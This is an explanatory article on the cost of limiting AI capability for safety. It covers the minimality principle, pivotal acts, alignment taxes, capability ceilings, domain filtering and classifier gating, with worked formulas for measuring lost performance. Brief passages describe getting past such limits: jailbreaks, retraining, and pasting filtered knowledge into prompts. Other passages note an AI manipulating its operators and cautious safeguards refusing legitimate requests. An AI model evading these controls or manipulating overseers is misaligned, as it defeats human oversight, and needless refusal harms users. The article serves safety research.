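# The performance cost of restricting an AI to minimal capability

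## What does it mean to restrict an AI to minimal capability?

Restricting an AI to minimal capability means giving it only as much ability as its task requires, even when its developer could make it more able. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The rationale is that an AI may fail in ways nobody foresaw, and a weaker one will do less damage when it fails. Least privilege, an older rule in computer security, similarly gives each program only the permissions it needs, but it limits what a program may access rather than what it can work out.

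A restricted system may do its task worse than the one its developer could have built without the restriction (the unrestricted baseline), and it may need more computing power or engineering time. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from today's language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text, and from restrictions much milder than the one alignment researchers first had in mind.

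### The minimality principle

The usual form of the proposal comes from *Minimality principle* (Yudkowsky, 2017). Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. The principle concerns the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to reason and plan across most fields of human knowledge. Yudkowsky assumes that its builders work in extreme danger and that making the AI slightly more powerful makes it slightly more dangerous. He concludes that, of the plans that would stop the AGIs built just after it from destroying the world, the first AGI should carry out the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from it.

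The same rule applies to the AI's own thinking. If a kind of thought is dangerous but sometimes necessary, the AI should have as few thoughts of that kind as it can. Yudkowsky's example is the search for a plan. Suppose a company tells an AI to cut a factory's electricity bill. If the AI searches only within engineering, it will come up with insulation and better scheduling. If it searches everything it knows, it may also come up with bribing the meter inspector or breaking into the utility's billing computers. Yudkowsky suggests a design in which routine operations search within a single domain. Searches across all domains would be rare, visible to the programmers and run only with their positive permission, and operators would have to validate the results.

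*Limited AGI*, an entry in the alignment theory wiki Arbital, summarises this as the instruction "don't run the search". The alternative is to let the AI search everywhere and then ensure its answer is harmless, which requires the builders to recognise every harmful answer.

MIRI (2017) called the idea "minimal aligned AGI" in its account of how the arrival of AGI might go well. The term refers to a system with only the capabilities needed to end the period in which AGI threatens a catastrophe. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that developers should make the system as safe as they can and also keep its abilities to the minimum. He was correcting some readers who took the phrase to mean a minimally aligned AGI, one whose developers had done as little safety work as they could get away with. A good plan should still fail safely if the system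 turns out much smarter than its builders intended.

Bensinger wants both because every additional ability that a developer has to align adds difficulty and points of failure. Leaving an ability out may therefore save some safety work, which could offset some of the lost performance, though nobody knows how much.

In 2023, MIRI shifted to seeking an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI (MIRI, 2024). The principle remains a proposal about what a developer should build if development goes ahead.

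### Pivotal acts and dangerous thinking

The plan that the first AGI carries out has to be what alignment researchers call a pivotal act, an action carried out with an advanced AI that prevents later AI projects from causing a catastrophe. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term more broadly, as any action that makes "a large positive difference a billion years later". The wiki's editors still try to keep the term from being used loosely, because almost any good deed has some faint influence on the far future and people are tempted to count their own work as pivotal.

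A deck of cards illustrates the difference between pivotal events and highly desirable ones. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and humanity keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, because the game stays the same. By this standard, neither curing cancer nor proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is pivotal, because neither would solve the alignment problem.

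One of Arbital's candidates for a pivotal act is to have an AI build a device for scanning human brains and running them as software. The AI's operators would then run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them about 27 years to work on alignment for each day that passes outside.

This example also shows that the plan requiring the least dangerous thinking may not be the one with the least dramatic actions. The AI is a "behaviorist genie", a system allowed to know a great deal about matter but not to model human minds in any detail. Persuading every government to stop AI research, for example, would take only words, but the AI would need detailed models of the people it was talking to, and an AI with such models could also manipulate its own operators. Building brain scanners with molecular machinery sounds far more alarming. But under Yudkowsky's principle, the developer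 should judge each plan by what it requires the AI to think about, and by that test the machinery might be the better choice.

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) uses burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on, as a stand-in for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky says this example mildly overestimates the power required. He does not recommend it, partly because machines that hunted down chips in the open world would be needlessly hard to align. People disagree about how much capability the easiest pivotal act would take, and the answer determines how low a developer can set the limit.

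### The alignment tax

Alignment researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what developers give up to make an AI system safe, compared with building an otherwise similar system without the safety measure. The definition in *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, includes money, developer time, extra compute and lost performance. The idea goes back to Yudkowsky. Paul Christiano, who led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, popularized the phrase.

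The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all its performance, so developers must choose between an unsafe AI and none. Christiano sees two ways to handle the cases in between. Companies and governments can accept the tax, or researchers can lower it until developers accept it without much persuasion.

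In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, described three kinds of cost. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned system, a development tax is the effort and expense of the safety work, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Restricting an AI to minimal capability can incur all three, but one can rise while another falls. For example, a small model does worse than a large one at most tasks but costs less to train.

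### Ceilings, removals and gates

Developers can limit an AI's capability in several ways. The evidence on the resulting loss of performance covers three: capability ceilings, domain removal and access gating.

A capability ceiling limits how able a system is overall, much as a speed limiter caps how fast a delivery van can go without restricting where it goes. Alignment Forum's *Task AGI* describes an AI that takes orders of limited scope from users and can complete them with a bounded amount of effort. Its builders could in principle limit its power to what those orders require. An AI that pursued open-ended goals on its own, by contrast, would presumably improve itself as far as it could. With current technology, the simplest way to impose a ceiling is to train a smaller model.

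Domain removal means training a model so that it lacks one field of knowledge or skill. It is like printing a school dictionary without swear words, so that no one can get those words out of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical material out of the training text to try to produce models that knew little medicine but kept the neighbouring field of biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous skills, which their models were too small to show even without filtering. The behaviorist genie is an older, purely theoretical example in which the missing field is human psychology.

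Yudkowsky doubts that abilities can be separated so neatly. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because any method of driving a red car also works on a blue one. The Arbital entry similarly argues that a general intelligence has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes that its builders could set at different strengths. Rathi and Radford did separate medicine from biology to a useful degree. However, their largest models were small by current standards, and facts about drugs may well be easier to separate from facts about cells than one general skill is from another.

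Access gating leaves the ability in the model and blocks or redirects the requests that would use it, much as a PIN blocks adult channels that a television still receives. The AI company Anthropic gated a model this way in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable 5, the version for the general public, uses separate AI systems called classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival one. When a classifier flags a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, which is called fallback. Anthropic released Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

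Of these restrictions, a capability ceiling comes closest to the minimality principle. It is the only one that weakens the system's thinking in every field at once, including the general planning that worries Yudkowsky most. But much depends on how the developer achieves it. In the discussion under *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a reader proposed building a system with a known flaw and keeping it too small for the flaw to show. The reply was that a developer who has to rely on this is probably in a really bad state, and that a system that never tries to solve problems its builders don't want solved is better than one that tries and fails for lack of hardware. By that standard, a small model only roughly meets the principle.

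Domain removal does better on that test, since a model that never learned a field has little knowledge of it to search. But its other abilities stay at full strength, so a model without medical knowledge can still make plans that combine all the fields it does know.

Access gating is the weakest match, although it superficially resembles Yudkowsky's example, in which the AI also keeps an ability but needs permission to use it. His gate would restrict a kind of thought, whereas Anthropic's classifiers filter requests to stop people from misusing the model. Once a request gets through, the model can use everything it knows to respond. If the danger lay in the model's own aims, filtering users' requests would leave it just as able to pursue them.

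Safeguards added after training also leave the underlying capability in place. Rathi and Radford point out that attackers can reach it with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or, if they can retrain the model, with further training. Anthropic reported that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across all types of request. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test, and Anthropic thinks it is likely impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely.

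The same feature makes gating a poor guide to how much performance would be lost under the principle. When no request in a session triggers the fallback, Fable 5 performs in effect as well as Mythos 5, because they are the same model. A system with a real capability ceiling would not have that extra capability available.

### Why the size of the cost matters

Under the minimality principle, a restricted AI must still be able to carry out its pivotal act. Arbital gives Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it as examples of perfectly safe "AIs" that can do nothing pivotal, and Yudkowsky makes the same point with a sponge in *AGI Ruin*. A percentage loss in performance therefore means little on its own. A 20% loss might be harmless if the developer's system has capability to spare, but it might make the plan fail if the system is only just capable enough.

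The system must also be ready in time. Yudkowsky supposes in *AGI Ruin* that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others will be able to do so. These numbers are a guess, but the argument does not depend on them. Restricting one developer's AI does not slow the others, so every month the restriction adds shortens that developer's lead. MIRI accordingly made it a condition of success that the careful project have a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. If the lead is twelve months and the restriction takes eight, four remain for all the other safety work and for the act itself.

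For some projects, delay may matter more than the cost of extra computing power. Leike argues that in a competitive market, even a 10% performance tax may be prohibitive, because customers will move to a rival whose model does the job more cheaply. For AI that does alignment research and has no customers to lose, he thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable, though delay would still hurt. A project built around a pivotal act looks more like the research case, because it could buy extra computing power but could not recover lost time. The comparison is imperfect, since the companies closest to AGI also sell AI products and need the revenue.

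In *Aligning adds time*, on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky lists a restricted design among the likely causes of delay. In this design, minor goals stay within a single domain and people monitor every major event, so the AI can go no faster than the people who have to approve its wider searches.

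## How would the cost be measured?

A restriction can lower test scores, raise computing bills, delay a release and take up engineers' time. These losses are measured in different units, and a developer can often trade one for another, for instance by buying more computing power to recover a lost score. A figure for the cost therefore means little unless the reader knows what the developer held fixed when measuring it.

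### Taxes and competitiveness

Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* compares a safer system with the one the same developer could otherwise have had, and separates the taxes on performance, development and time to deployment. It defines the performance tax separately for each capability. If the unaligned model has performance Z on a capability and the aligned model reaches only Z′, there is a tax on that capability, so a model can have a large tax on chemistry and none on translation. The tax can also be negative. For example, most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, to raw models of similar size. The development tax covers the researchers' time, human feedback and compute used for safety work.

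*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares a system with its rivals instead. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if its developers can finish it at most a little later than rivals finish theirs. A system can do badly under one scheme and well under the other. A developer far ahead of everyone else could give up much of its system's ability, a heavy performance tax, and still have the best system available.

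Leike counts extra compute for running the model as a performance tax and extra compute for building it as a development tax, whereas Kokotajlo puts both under cost.

| What the restriction costs | Tax | Competitiveness at stake | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost performance | Performance | Performance | Score gap |
| Extra compute to run the model | Performance | Cost | Inference tax |
| Extra compute to train the model | Development | Cost | Slowdown and penalty |
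| Slower development | Time to deployment | Date | Delay |
| Added engineering | Development | Cost, and date if the work holds up release | Hours and wages |

The most important measure depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo imagines a world in which the first AI past some level of ability improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. In that world, a project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build than a rival's, even if the system is twice as capable and half the price. If AI instead takes over the economy gradually, price and quality decide the outcome and the completion date hardly matters. If powerful factions are scheming against each other, each needs the cleverest AI advisers it can get and will pay almost anything for them.

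Kokotajlo applies this to AIs designed to avoid big effects on the world. Such an AI would make a poor adviser to a leader in a power struggle, but it might compete well in an ordinary economy. A project built around a pivotal act has to finish before its rivals, so it looks most like the contest over dates.

### The score gap

In an invented example, a company builds a model to help design bridges. It worries that the model could also help someone make explosives, so it filters chemistry out of the training text. This also removes material on rust and the setting of concrete, which the model needs for bridge design. On a test of 100 design problems, the unrestricted baseline solves 84 and the restricted model solves 60.

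score gap = Z − Z′ = 84 − 60 = 24 points

Developers have usually measured performance taxes this way, on standard benchmarks. The method is simple, but the size of a gap depends on the test. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone scores 25%. A model that falls from 45% to 25% has lost 20 points on paper and everything it knew in practice. One correction is to divide the gap by the baseline's score above chance:

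share of ability lost = (Z − Z′) / (Z − chance)

For that model the result is 20 / 20, or 100%. Correcting for chance matters for domain removal. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, so the raw gap would understate how much medical knowledge they had lost.

Test points also have no dollar value, so the bridge company cannot tell from "24 points" whether the restriction will cost it a thousand dollars or put it out of business.

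### Extra compute to run the model

Leike prefers to measure the gap by the extra compute needed to close it during inference, which is the running of a finished model. If the restricted model needs T% more inference compute to get from Z′ back to Z, the tax is T%.

One way to spend the extra compute is best-of-n, in which the model answers the same question n times and the developer keeps the best answer. If the developer does this on a fraction f of all tasks, and each answer costs about the same, then:

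inference tax = f × (n − 1) × 100%

Leike counts best-of-2 on every task as a 100% tax, which agrees with the formula because the model produces one extra answer per task. But Leike counts best-of-4 on a tenth of tasks as 4 × 10% = 40%. By the same method it should be 3 × 10% = 30%, because the model would have produced one of the four answers anyway. The 40% figure would be right if the developer ran the model once on every task, threw away its answers to the hard tenth and generated four new answers for each of those tasks.

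Suppose the bridge model has a 60% chance of solving any given problem, attempts are independent, and the company can reliably recognise a correct design. Two attempts both fail 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so the score rises to 84%, matching the baseline, with an inference tax of 100%. The company should also count the cost of checking the designs, which could be substantial if each check is a full structural simulation.

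A tax that is large as a percentage can still be a small sum. Leike imagines AI systems doing alignment research using compute worth 1% of the cost of developing the next model. A 1,000% tax would raise that share to 11%. A 100% tax would matter much more to the bridge company, which has to run its model for every customer.

### Extra compute to train the model

Researchers who train restricted models from scratch usually express the cost in training compute. They often compare the models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen.

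Researchers first train several unrestricted models with different amounts of compute and plot loss against compute on logarithmic axes, where the points fall close to a straight line. Next, they train the restricted model with compute C and measure its loss. Then they find C′, the smaller amount of compute at which the unrestricted line has the same loss. Rathi and Radford estimated C′ by interpolating between their unfiltered models.

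slowdown = C / C′

compute penalty = 1 − C′ / C = 1 − 1 / slowdown

Suppose the bridge company trains its restricted model with 10²⁴ operations and gets a loss of 2.058 on engineering text. Its unrestricted models have losses of 2.20 at 10²³ operations and 2.00 at 10²⁴. On logarithmic axes, 2.058 lies about 70% of the way from the smaller model to the larger one, so C′ is about 5 × 10²³. The slowdown is 2 and the penalty is 50%, meaning an unrestricted model could reach the same loss with about half the compute.

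The slowdown and the compute penalty carry the same information but leave very different impressions. A slowdown of 100 sounds far worse than a slowdown of 2, while the matching penalties of 99% and 50% look fairly close. When the cost is small, the penalty and the percentage slowdown are nearly equal. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes the cost of removing biology from a small model as a 5% compute penalty and as a 6% slowing of training, and rounding can account for the difference.

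A slowdown counts as a cost only if it is measured on the retain domain. A large slowdown on the forget domain, such as Rathi and Radford's figure of more than 7,000 for medical text, means that the restriction worked.

### Turning a slowdown into a delay

A restricted model that wastes compute lags behind the unrestricted baseline, and the lag shrinks in calendar time if the whole field is moving quickly. The conversion uses effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it is gᵗ times larger after t years. The restricted developer reaches today's unrestricted level when gᵗ equals the slowdown, so:

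delay in years = ln(slowdown) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. For software, the earlier essay's best guess is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Multiplying the two gives a central value for g of about 50 and a range from 10 to 250.

| Slowdown | Penalty | Delay if g = 10 | Delay if g = 50 | Delay if g = 250 |
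|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5% | 8 days | 5 days | 3 days |
| 2 | 50% | 3.6 months | 2.1 months | 1.5 months |
| 100 | 99% | 2 years | 14 months | 10 months |

The bridge company, which has a slowdown of 2, would be about two months behind. Because of the logarithms, this estimate is less uncertain than its inputs. Across the table, the delays vary by a factor of only 2.4, while g varies by a factor of 25.

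That is fortunate, because estimates of software progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16 to 60 by tracking the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level of ability. The MIRI analysis may be the closest fit here, since a restricted developer is also trying to reach a level someone else could already reach. With fivefold growth in training compute included, estimates from 3 to 60 put the bridge company between one and a half and three months behind.

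The bigger weakness is the assumption that growth is steady. Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted a trend to losses that OpenAI had published for its own models (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A restricted model whose loss was 0.01 too high would have been five and a half months behind on the old trend, but would be only 23 days behind on the new one.

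If rivals are also speeding up, they gain more in those 23 days than they used to, so a shorter delay isn't necessarily less harmful.

The formula also leaves out the time it takes to build and test the restriction, which adds to the delay. It assumes that the developer waits for better methods and more chips. A developer who can double its compute at once spends more money but loses no time, so including both the full compute bill and the full delay would count the same loss twice. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could train for longer instead. At a slowdown of 2, a three-month run would take six months, which is slightly worse than waiting two months. At a slowdown of 1.05, the extra training would take only four or five days.

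### What loss leaves out

All of this uses loss as a stand-in for ability, which is reasonable partly because loss on the same text remains informative long after models have become too capable for the benchmarks of their day. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* uses log-perplexity, another name for this kind of loss, to track the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards.

But the measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which developers reward the model for doing tasks well (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. A lower loss doesn't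 guarantee a higher score either, because GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report of Kaplan's figures.

So a developer who restricted a model during reinforcement learning could measure a slowdown of 1, which would indicate no loss, and still have given up most of what separates o3 from GPT-4o. The frontier on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. If Kaplan's index, an Anthropic version of it, uses comparable points, a 22-point loss would equal about 19 months of progress.

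Small differences in loss are also hard to translate into differences in ability. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics when it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, which nobody could have predicted from that number. If a restriction raised the log-perplexity to 0.80, the model might lose a little fluency or an entire skill. OpenAI expects that as loss approaches its unknown minimum, ever smaller improvements will correspond to larger gains in ability.

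Task length is closer than loss to what a user cares about. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* compared training compute with time horizon within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes. If the line holds for restricted models, cutting training compute by a given percentage shortens the tasks a model can handle by a fixed percentage. Someone who needs the AI to work alone for a week would find that much more useful to know than a change in loss.

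### Putting a price on engineering

Engineering time is easy to count but hard to compare with compute. METR (2026) has suggested measuring human labour, experiments and the running of AI agents in a single currency. It tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Much of that time went into ideas that failed.

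At that rate, a restriction that slowed training by 5% would take about 80 hours and $12,500 of work to offset. Five percent of a $250,000 training run is also $12,500, so buying extra compute is cheaper for smaller runs and engineering work is cheaper for larger ones. METR stresses that its figure is very uncertain, and speeding up a frontier training run is a different job from speeding up a tiny one, but the same comparison should still apply. The same speed-ups would also benefit the unrestricted baseline, so the calculation estimates the cost of the slowdown but doesn't show that the work would close the gap between the two.

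When a loss has no obvious compute equivalent, one can ask people what they would give up to avoid it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The question was hypothetical and the respondents like these tools, but their answers suggest how much a developer could lose if a restriction also applied to the AI it uses for its own research, because slower research would delay everything else.

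### Finding a baseline

Each measure requires an unrestricted twin, which is the same model trained without the restriction. Rathi and Radford could train a twin at every size because their largest models had only 1.8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. For a frontier system, a twin could nearly double the training bill.

Shilov and colleagues found a partial way around this. Their method steers knowledge of the unwanted field into a small set of parameters during training, which the developer deletes afterwards. One training run yields a version of the model with that knowledge and a version without it. But the version with the knowledge is an imperfect baseline, because it went through the same altered training and may already have lost some performance. Shilov and colleagues got their 5% penalty by comparing the restricted model with a separate model trained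 in the ordinary way.

A rival's model is a worse comparison than an otherwise identical model without the restriction, because developers train on different data, test on different text and split text into tokens differently, all of which changes the loss. Microsoft compared its MAI-2 Base model directly with OpenAI's, reporting a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its own. Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test text and happened to split text in the same way, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Even then, the comparison cannot separate the effect of a restriction from the effects of every other difference between the two companies.

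The problem is worse for the minimality principle, because the unrestricted twin is the system that the developer has decided is too dangerous to build. The developer would have to measure the slowdown on smaller, safer models and extrapolate, but a slowdown can change with scale. Epoch AI describes a similar gap that grew with scale, between the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Anyone who assumed that the first ratio would hold after this 30-fold increase in compute would have underestimated the Transformer's advantage by a factor of about four.

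Delays also have to be measured against a baseline, which is the schedule the developer would otherwise have kept. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date. The article is openly hostile to Anthropic and accepts that something in the schedule probably did move, but its objection applies to any developer that reports its own delays.

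### Averages and refusals

The bridge company's 24-point gap could come almost entirely from one type of problem, even though it looks like a moderate, general decline. Suppose that 70 of the problems concern loads and 30 concern corrosion, and that the baseline solved 59 of the load problems and 25 of the corrosion problems, while the restricted model solved 58 and 2. The restricted model almost matches the baseline on loads but fails nearly all the corrosion problems. Customers in a dry climate might not notice any difference, but the model should not be used to design a pier, where corrosion matters more.

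Averages can also hide a performance cost. When Shilov and colleagues filtered biology articles out of Wikipedia, they kept the number of training steps the same, so the model trained more on other subjects. Compared with the unfiltered model, its loss was lower on general topics such as history and geography, but higher on subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry. An average across both groups might have shown no performance cost.

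The same problem can arise within a single subject, since a few tokens with very high losses can raise the average even when the model predicts the rest as well as before. Shilov and colleagues checked for this by plotting the loss on each token of their biology test. They found that losses had risen broadly, which is better evidence than a higher average alone that the model had lost its knowledge of biology.

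Access gating distorts scores in a different way. Benchmarks often mark a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that could have solved a problem gets the same mark as one that could not. If a gated model hands a share r of its requests to a weaker model, then:

observed score = (1 − r) × a + r × b

Here a is the main model's accuracy on the requests it keeps, and b is the weaker model's accuracy on the ones it receives. With a plain refusal, b is zero. If a is 84%, b is 60% and the classifiers block 5% of requests, the score is 82.8%. With refusals it would be 79.8%, even though the main model is equally able in both cases.

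The measurement should still include refusals. Leike counts refusing legitimate requests as a performance tax, and gives the example of DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose cautious safeguards made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. For the customer, a refusal is no better than a model's inability to help. A useful evaluation would therefore report refusals separately, including how many of the blocked requests were harmless. It would also compare both models' accuracy on the same questions, because classifiers don't block at random. If they mostly block difficult chemistry questions, the gated model's accuracy on the remaining questions will be misleadingly high.

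### Losses that extra compute cannot restore

The breakdown by subject shows that the bridge model missed 12 load problems and 28 corrosion problems. With retries, it might eventually solve all 12 load problems. But if it knows nothing about rust, it will get the same 28 corrosion problems wrong every time, so its score can never exceed 72. The inference tax for reaching 84 is then infinite, not the 100% calculated by assuming that a second try could help with every problem.

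The company could probably fix this by buying a handbook and pasting its chapter on corrosion into each request. An attacker could do the same with a chapter on explosives, and Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to be vulnerable to this.

A slowdown of 2 means that an unrestricted model needs half the compute to match the restricted one. Doubling the restricted model's compute would close the gap only if both models improve at the same rate as compute grows. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute reduces the logarithm of the restricted model's loss by only half as much as the unrestricted model's. The restricted model then needs four times the compute to catch up, and with a slowdown of 100 it needs 10,000 times. If its loss stops falling altogether, no amount of compute will close the gap. Rathi and Radford found a slower rate of improvement on medical text, where they wanted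 one. A developer should check that the same thing is not happening on the retain domain before using the delay formula, which assumes that the slowdown stays constant.

With a capability ceiling, restoring the lost score may defeat the purpose. If a small model can match a large one by making a thousand attempts and using a checker to pick the best, the whole system has the large model's ability at that task. Whether this breaks the minimality principle depends on what the extra compute does. Trying a thousand beam designs using only engineering knowledge might add little danger, but generating a thousand plans that draw on everything the model knows would be much closer to the unrestricted search that Yudkowsky wants to avoid. In the second case, the developer has to accept the lower score, and the cost of the ceiling is the full difference between the two models' scores.

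## How low can a ceiling on overall ability be set, and what does it cost?

A lower score only matters to a developer if the task needs the missing ability. A pocket calculator can't write poetry, but that doesn't make it worse at adding up a bill. For a project with a single task, how much a ceiling hurts performance depends mostly on the task's threshold, the least ability needed to do it.

### A cost curve with a step

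Suppose a team wants an AI to design a satellite, and the job needs a score of 60 on a scale where the unrestricted baseline scores 100. Lowering the ceiling from 100 to 60 makes no difference to the team, because the satellite still works, but any lower ceiling makes the project fail completely. If every extra point of ability makes the AI slightly more dangerous, as Yudkowsky assumes, the best ceiling is exactly 60.

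In practice, the chance of success would rise steeply with ability rather than jump all at once. Suppose the design takes 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes the job 90% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 95% only 0.6% of the time. On a test of single steps, the best and worst of these systems would score only about five percentage points apart, despite the large difference in how often they finish the job.

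Lowering the ceiling reduces performance less where the team can check for mistakes and retry. A pivotal act may not allow that. *AGI Ruin* points out that a team would not get a thousand failed attempts at burning all the world's GPUs, because people would notice.

The team probably won't know the threshold in advance either. Suppose it could lie anywhere from 50 to 70 with equal probability, and each point of ability adds half a percentage point to the chance of a disaster. Then:

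chance of success = chance that the ability suffices × chance of no disaster

The team's chance of success is 50% × 70% = 35% with a ceiling of 60, 100% × 65% = 65% with a ceiling of 70, and 100% × 50% = 50% with no ceiling. The team does best with a ceiling at the top of the plausible range, so not knowing the threshold exposes it to extra danger but loses no performance. If it could find out the threshold before setting the ceiling, its chance of success would average 70%. A ceiling below 70 would be better only if the danger climbed more than twice as fast.

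A company selling a general assistant loses customers more gradually as it lowers the ceiling, because they have many different thresholds. For any one customer, the assistant may still go abruptly from useful to inadequate. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese news report, describes an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which argues that businesses care more about whether a model is good enough for practical use than about how able it is. RedMonk takes the leading closed models of November 2025 as one marker of "good enough". It thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reached that level in April 2026 or by July at the latest. A business that needed only that level would have lost a lot by using an open model in January and very little by August.

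### The dispute over the threshold for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky thinks an AI must be highly capable to stop rival developers from building one that destroys the world. The rivals are about as capable as the leading developer and don't want to be stopped. If a weak AI were enough, people could probably stop them now without AI, and they can't. The leader therefore needs a system that can do things its builders couldn't work out themselves, and *AGI Ruin* argues that no system that capable is weak enough to be safe by default. It compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively keep it stable. An AI that posted scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would be much safer, but it wouldn't stop a rival from destroying the world six months later.

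If this is right, even the lowest ceiling that leaves an AI useful also leaves it capable enough to be dangerous. A ceiling could still reduce the danger, but the developer would have to solve most of the alignment problem anyway.

The argument is weaker on what kind of power the act requires. An AI can do things people can't by being smarter, but also by being faster or more numerous. Ten thousand copies of a competent engineer, working around the clock, might finish in a month what no human team could finish in time. A ceiling on each copy's ability would then reduce performance little. But the builders would have to worry about what the copies could do together, so some of the danger would shift from the individual copies to the group rather than disappear.

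Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, accepts that no weak pivotal act exists but objects to making one institution carry out the whole change. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) describes an "AI immune system", in which the internet is far more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Several states and companies could each build and install part of it. Critch thinks this would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because a lab that plans to act alone frightens its rivals into racing. Such a lab would also have to hire people willing to break the law and override other countries' borders.

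Critch is mainly concerned with politics, but the proposal also affects how low the ceiling can be set. A single AI that does everything needs enough ability for the hardest part of the work and enough breadth for all of it. If many institutions share the work, most of their systems can be narrower and weaker, and people may manage some parts without advanced AI.

The hardest part of the work still determines the highest level of ability needed. Yudkowsky asked Critch what "way more secure" meant, and whether it required AIs with superhuman security skills to rewrite the world's software. He also asked who would run the pulse emitters and what would happen to countries that refused monitoring. Another commenter suspected that any system able to detect rogue AI would have to be so complicated that a superhuman hacker could break into it. If so, dividing up the work would make the politics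 less alarming but wouldn't lower the ceiling for the AI that handles security.

### Alignment research as the task

Leike proposes having AI do alignment research, a task with a lower threshold. In 2023 he led an OpenAI team with this aim. The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the plan as building a trustworthy AI researcher at about human level and using it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike had earlier called such a system a minimal viable product for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once, and people often find it easier to recognise a good idea than to have one. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, one commenter considered getting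 good research out of early AI systems about as important as people doing the research themselves.

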